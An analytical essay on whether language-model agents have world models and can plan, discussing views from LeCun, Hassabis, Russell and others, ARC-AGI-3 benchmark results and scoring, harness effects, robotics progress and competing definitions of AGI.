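Hardly anyone disputes that intelligence involves predicting consequences. According to Quanta Magazine, LeCun, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio all believe world models are essential. A theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents that are competent at many multi-step goals also supports the idea, but it doesn't require the world model to be a separate, purpose-built module.

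The sceptical argument can shift between two meanings of "world model". The term may mean any usable knowledge of what actions do, which general intelligence surely needs but language models may already have. It may also mean a purpose-built predictor like LeCun's, which language models clearly lack, but sceptics would then have to show that general intelligence needs one.

Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses "world model" in the broader sense. "The LLM already has a very good world model," Kanazawa says in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, adding that researchers don't really understand how it works. But building a system that takes in a continuous stream of input and updates its understanding as it acts is still a big open problem, and Kanazawa thinks AGI is impossible without solving it.

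Dubois (2026) argues in *From Tokens to States* that a language model is a world model by definition: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. This is correct but proves little, because adding a token to a text doesn't predict what will happen in a shop. Dubois's evidence from inside the models is better. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello encoded the positions of all the pieces, which researchers could read from its activity with over 99% accuracy. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* replies that people can play Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way. Dubois also concedes that current language models can't plan with the kind of predictor LeCun wants.

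Stuart Russell, another Berkeley computer scientist, disputes that world models are a new idea. Russell told Brodsky that AI has used them since the 1950s, and that calling them new is like suggesting that mathematics could be useful for physics. More importantly, Russell argues that a single, uniform world model makes planning intractable, as if someone had to plan a holiday by working out 800 million muscle movements in advance. People cope by using many models at different levels of detail. On this view, a better predictor alone wouldn't be enough. The robot experiments fit this view, since a second, slower model helped more than a larger fast one.

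Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute once held a view closer to LeCun's. Mitchell (2023) wrote in *AI's challenge of understanding the world* that AI systems seemed to lack rich internal models of the causes of events. 蒋 (2026) reports in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* that Mitchell still thinks world models would improve AI, but now complains that the term has come to stand for everything current systems lack. Mitchell sees a separate weakness in AI systems, which don't know what they know or how uncertain their own predictions are. The agents that misjudged how much time or how many tokens they would need had this weakness, and they could have it even if they were excellent at predicting a shop's customers.

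*Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) accepts the need for world models but argues that they should simulate every possibility an agent could act on, including social and mental ones. Such a model could help with running a business as well as moving a cup. The paper's proposed system, PAN, includes a language model and learns by generating observations. LeCun says researchers should abandon such generative methods for understanding the real world. Researchers can therefore agree that current AI falls short and still disagree about whether language models are part of the solution.

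Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, rejects the conclusion itself and holds that current systems already meet a common-sense notion of AGI. The disagreement is mainly about what "AGI" means, and no planning experiment could settle it.

### Whether "cannot" describes the architecture or today's models

Language models can predict some consequences of actions. A trained language model forecast a simulated company ten steps ahead far better than assuming nothing would change did. But language model agents predict less reliably over long periods and often don't act on the good predictions they make. The agents buying produce in SMB Bench, for example, often ignored their own forecasts.

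That weaker claim describes the systems people have tested so far. To show that the architecture is at fault, a sceptic would need evidence that the failure persists however the systems are trained, and most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't. In the taxi experiment, for example, how well networks of the same type handled detours depended mostly on the routes in their training data.

The robot planners had a short range mainly because they lacked a source of subgoals and a better way to score plans. A much larger predictor did not extend that range, which makes this limit look harder to fix, but nearby subgoals helped greatly. An engineer could add both missing parts without replacing the predictor.

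Learning from experience is a better candidate for a deep limit. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so an agent that runs a shop for a year has to rely on whatever it writes down. Notes can also preserve mistakes, as when one rental agent wrote down a false rule about reusing equipment. Hassabis also lists continual learning among the missing pieces. It is still unclear whether better notes could be enough or models will have to update their weights as they work.

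### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

The fastest recent change came on a benchmark designed to test this kind of adaptation. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo and a click, and receives no instructions. It has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win, which requires building a world model and planning with it.

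The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

A player that needs twice as many actions as a person to complete a level scores 25% on it, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The human figure used for comparison is roughly the median among people who completed the level. Beating it earns a small bonus, and later levels carry more weight. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, so its statement that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that a typical person could.

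In March 2026, the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In a game with five levels, the easy opening level is worth one-fifteenth of the total, so a model that completed only that level in every game, as fast as a person, would have scored 6.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

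Other companies' best models are close behind. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, apparently also on adapted setups. But many smaller models released in the same months still score below 10%.

Squaring makes the rise look steeper than the change in behaviour. A player that went from taking five times as many actions as a person to taking the same number would raise its score from 4% to 100%. Squaring also makes a middling score hard to interpret. A model could score 70.3% by finishing every level with 19% more actions than a person, or by matching people in most games and failing in the rest. The second seems more likely, because ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

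Astra's play is better evidence about world models than its score. It wrote itself notes in its own shorthand on the positions of objects, the rules and the next moves. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. In a maze with moving guards, it wrote programs to find routes and to model combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. These programs count as a learned world model because Astra inferred the rules from what it observed.

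It is less clear how much these games show about planning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a paper from November 2026, argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. Models receive the picture as a grid of whole numbers, the "integer grids" of the title. If the paper is right, the low scores in March were poor evidence that models couldn't plan, and the high scores since then are weaker evidence that they have learned to. The benchmark's designers had argued against this explanation. With a hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game while reading the same kind of grid, but it stayed at 0% on another, so the answer may differ from game to game.

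### What the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out

*ARC-AGI-3* lists several resources that an intelligent system should use sparingly, including data, time, computation and risk, but it measures only actions. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, and nothing in a game moves until the player acts, so an agent can think for an hour about a single step without missing a deadline.

On the adapted setup, Astra used about half as many actions as the human baseline on average, and fewer on 96% of levels. But it cost much more than people did. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while human testers received about $13 per attempt and another $5 for each game they completed. Whether Astra is "as efficient as a human" therefore depends on whether actions or money is the scarce resource.

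The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and most take a person a few minutes. Some contain limits, such as a level in which the player has three lives, but none involves customers who leave a month after a price rise or competitors who react. ARC Prize itself says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's result isn't proof of AGI.

Still, the result is a reason to be wary of the missing step in the sceptical argument. The designers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but within six months a model had matched people on the designers' own measure. Progress on long business simulations such as Vending-Bench 2 has been slower and less even, so the speed of progress on one kind of task is a poor guide to the other.

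### Whether notes, ledgers and code count

The two ARC-AGI-3 setups differ mainly in what the model retains. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. This difference has a large effect on scores. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one. The Decoder reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official setup, where its reasoning disappeared after each action.

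The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for declaring an AGI era based on the higher score. The criticism is fair if OpenAI's claim is about the model without the harness. But people don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the adapted setup seems closer to how people played. The standard setup also tests how well a model decides what to write down, which is useful for comparing models but is a different skill.

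The same question arises with money and stock. A bookkeeper who uses a ledger is still competent, and it would be odd to deny an AI system credit because it keeps its stock count in a file. It matters more who made the record-keeping system and whether it works on a new problem. The hand-built harness that took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game and left it at zero on another owed much of its success to the people who designed it. Astra wrote different tools for each game, so the model itself had the skill to make them. ARC Prize (2026) also gave first place in an open competition to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, so this approach isn't restricted to the largest models.

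By this standard, the game simulators in which people specify the rules for health and ammunition provide little evidence about general intelligence, however well they work. An agent that noticed it was double-booking tents and wrote its own script to check for this would provide more. The rental agents had no way to run such a script, so their failures don't show that they couldn't have written one. Even with a perfect ledger, they would still have to work out what a tent is worth to next week's customers.

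### Robots and language agents fail differently

The measured causes of failure differ between robot planners and business agents, although arguments about AGI often treat a clumsy robot and a bankrupt simulated company as evidence of the same defect. The robot planners had trouble scoring a short prediction against a distant goal. The business agents misread delayed effects, charged too little or ignored their own forecasts. We therefore can't judge how well GPT-6 Astra plans a budget from a small latent model that loses track of a drawer twenty steps away, or count a loss at a simulated wholesaler as evidence against JEPA.

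Neither robotics nor research on business agents has shown a system that reliably learns what a scarce resource is worth in unfamiliar conditions. But researchers have tested this far less in robots, so the shared gap is partly due to a lack of experiments.

Robots have also improved since LeCun compared them with cats. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The second result is more relevant to LeCun's argument, because a language model that can control a body at all must have learned something about what movements do.

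Neither result shows the all-round ability LeCun has in mind. The Mercedes test was a proof of concept on a narrow job, and Astra failed in 39 attempts even in simulation. A cat can land on a window ledge it has never seen before, but nobody seems to have built a test of that kind of flexibility that both a robot and a cat could take.

People who build robots mostly blame a shortage of data. Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition, a company that trains models on recordings of video games, says in ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* that robots have nothing comparable to the text of the internet. Dubois estimates that there are about a billion recorded actions with their results, compared with ten trillion tokens of text. If data is the main obstacle, progress depends on how fast companies can collect or simulate it. General Intuition expects thousands of specialised robots in the near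 future, but considers a general-purpose robot much harder to build.

### A person, a firm or a fixed rule

In the business simulation CEO-Bench, every model earned less than a simple program with fixed rules. Losing to a program is not in itself a sign of low intelligence, since calculators beat people at arithmetic, and this program's designers knew the simulator. It is more telling that agents able to write their own scripts didn't find and follow such a simple rule, though this counts for less where the rule depended on information they couldn't see.

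Matching a successful firm is a demanding standard for an agent, because the firm has software and specialists such as accountants and buyers, and has survived while many of its competitors closed. The test is sensible for someone who wants to hand a company over to an agent, but most people would fail it.

Most definitions of AGI compare AI with people, but this comparison has the least evidence. CEO-Bench has no human runs, and the football simulation had only six human players, all beginners. A fair test would give people and agents the same tools, practice and information. It would also have to specify whether the people are experienced managers or people with no management experience, because the best current agents might well lose to the experienced managers but beat the others.

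### How the answer depends on the definition

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Hassabis requires AGI to have the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, makes forecasts about a lower threshold, "minimal AGI", which is a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. LeCun dislikes the term AGI because human intelligence is itself specialised. His goal is human-level understanding of the real world.

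| Standard | What the planning evidence implies |
|---|---|
| A common-sense notion of AGI (Wilson) | Little, since many people would also run a company badly |
| The cognitive tasks people can typically do (Legg) | Double bookings and poor estimates of their own working time count against current agents, but few tests include people |
| Any skill a person can learn, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Leading models match people in actions on short games, but cost more, and long tasks remain largely untested |
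| The brain's full cognitive range (Hassabis) | Unreliable planning over months counts directly against current systems |
| Human-level understanding of the real world (LeCun) | The limits of robots matter most, and success in text or on a grid matters little |

The stricter standards also cover abilities other than planning. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Hassabis has proposed a test in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 must derive general relativity. A system could pass this test but fail at running a rental shop, or the reverse.

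Hassabis agrees with the sceptics about many of the weaknesses of today's systems. In April 2026, he named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. All three would help an agent keep its commitments over a season. Yet he expects AGI within two to three years, so he and LeCun disagree mainly about how soon, and by what route, researchers can fix these weaknesses.

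Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Google DeepMind as a whole now says AGI is close. According to Digg, in November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

The people making these forecasts can see unreleased systems, which is a reason to take them seriously. But their company is trying to build AGI, and their forecasts have changed quickly. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis was still saying 5–10 years in December 2025, and that he has acknowledged some of the urgent language was meant to make governments and the public pay attention. Shortening the estimate to 2–3 years in less than a year may be a reasonable response to results such as Astra's, but it also suggests that the estimate could move again, in either direction, when someone measures how these systems manage a real budget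 for a year.
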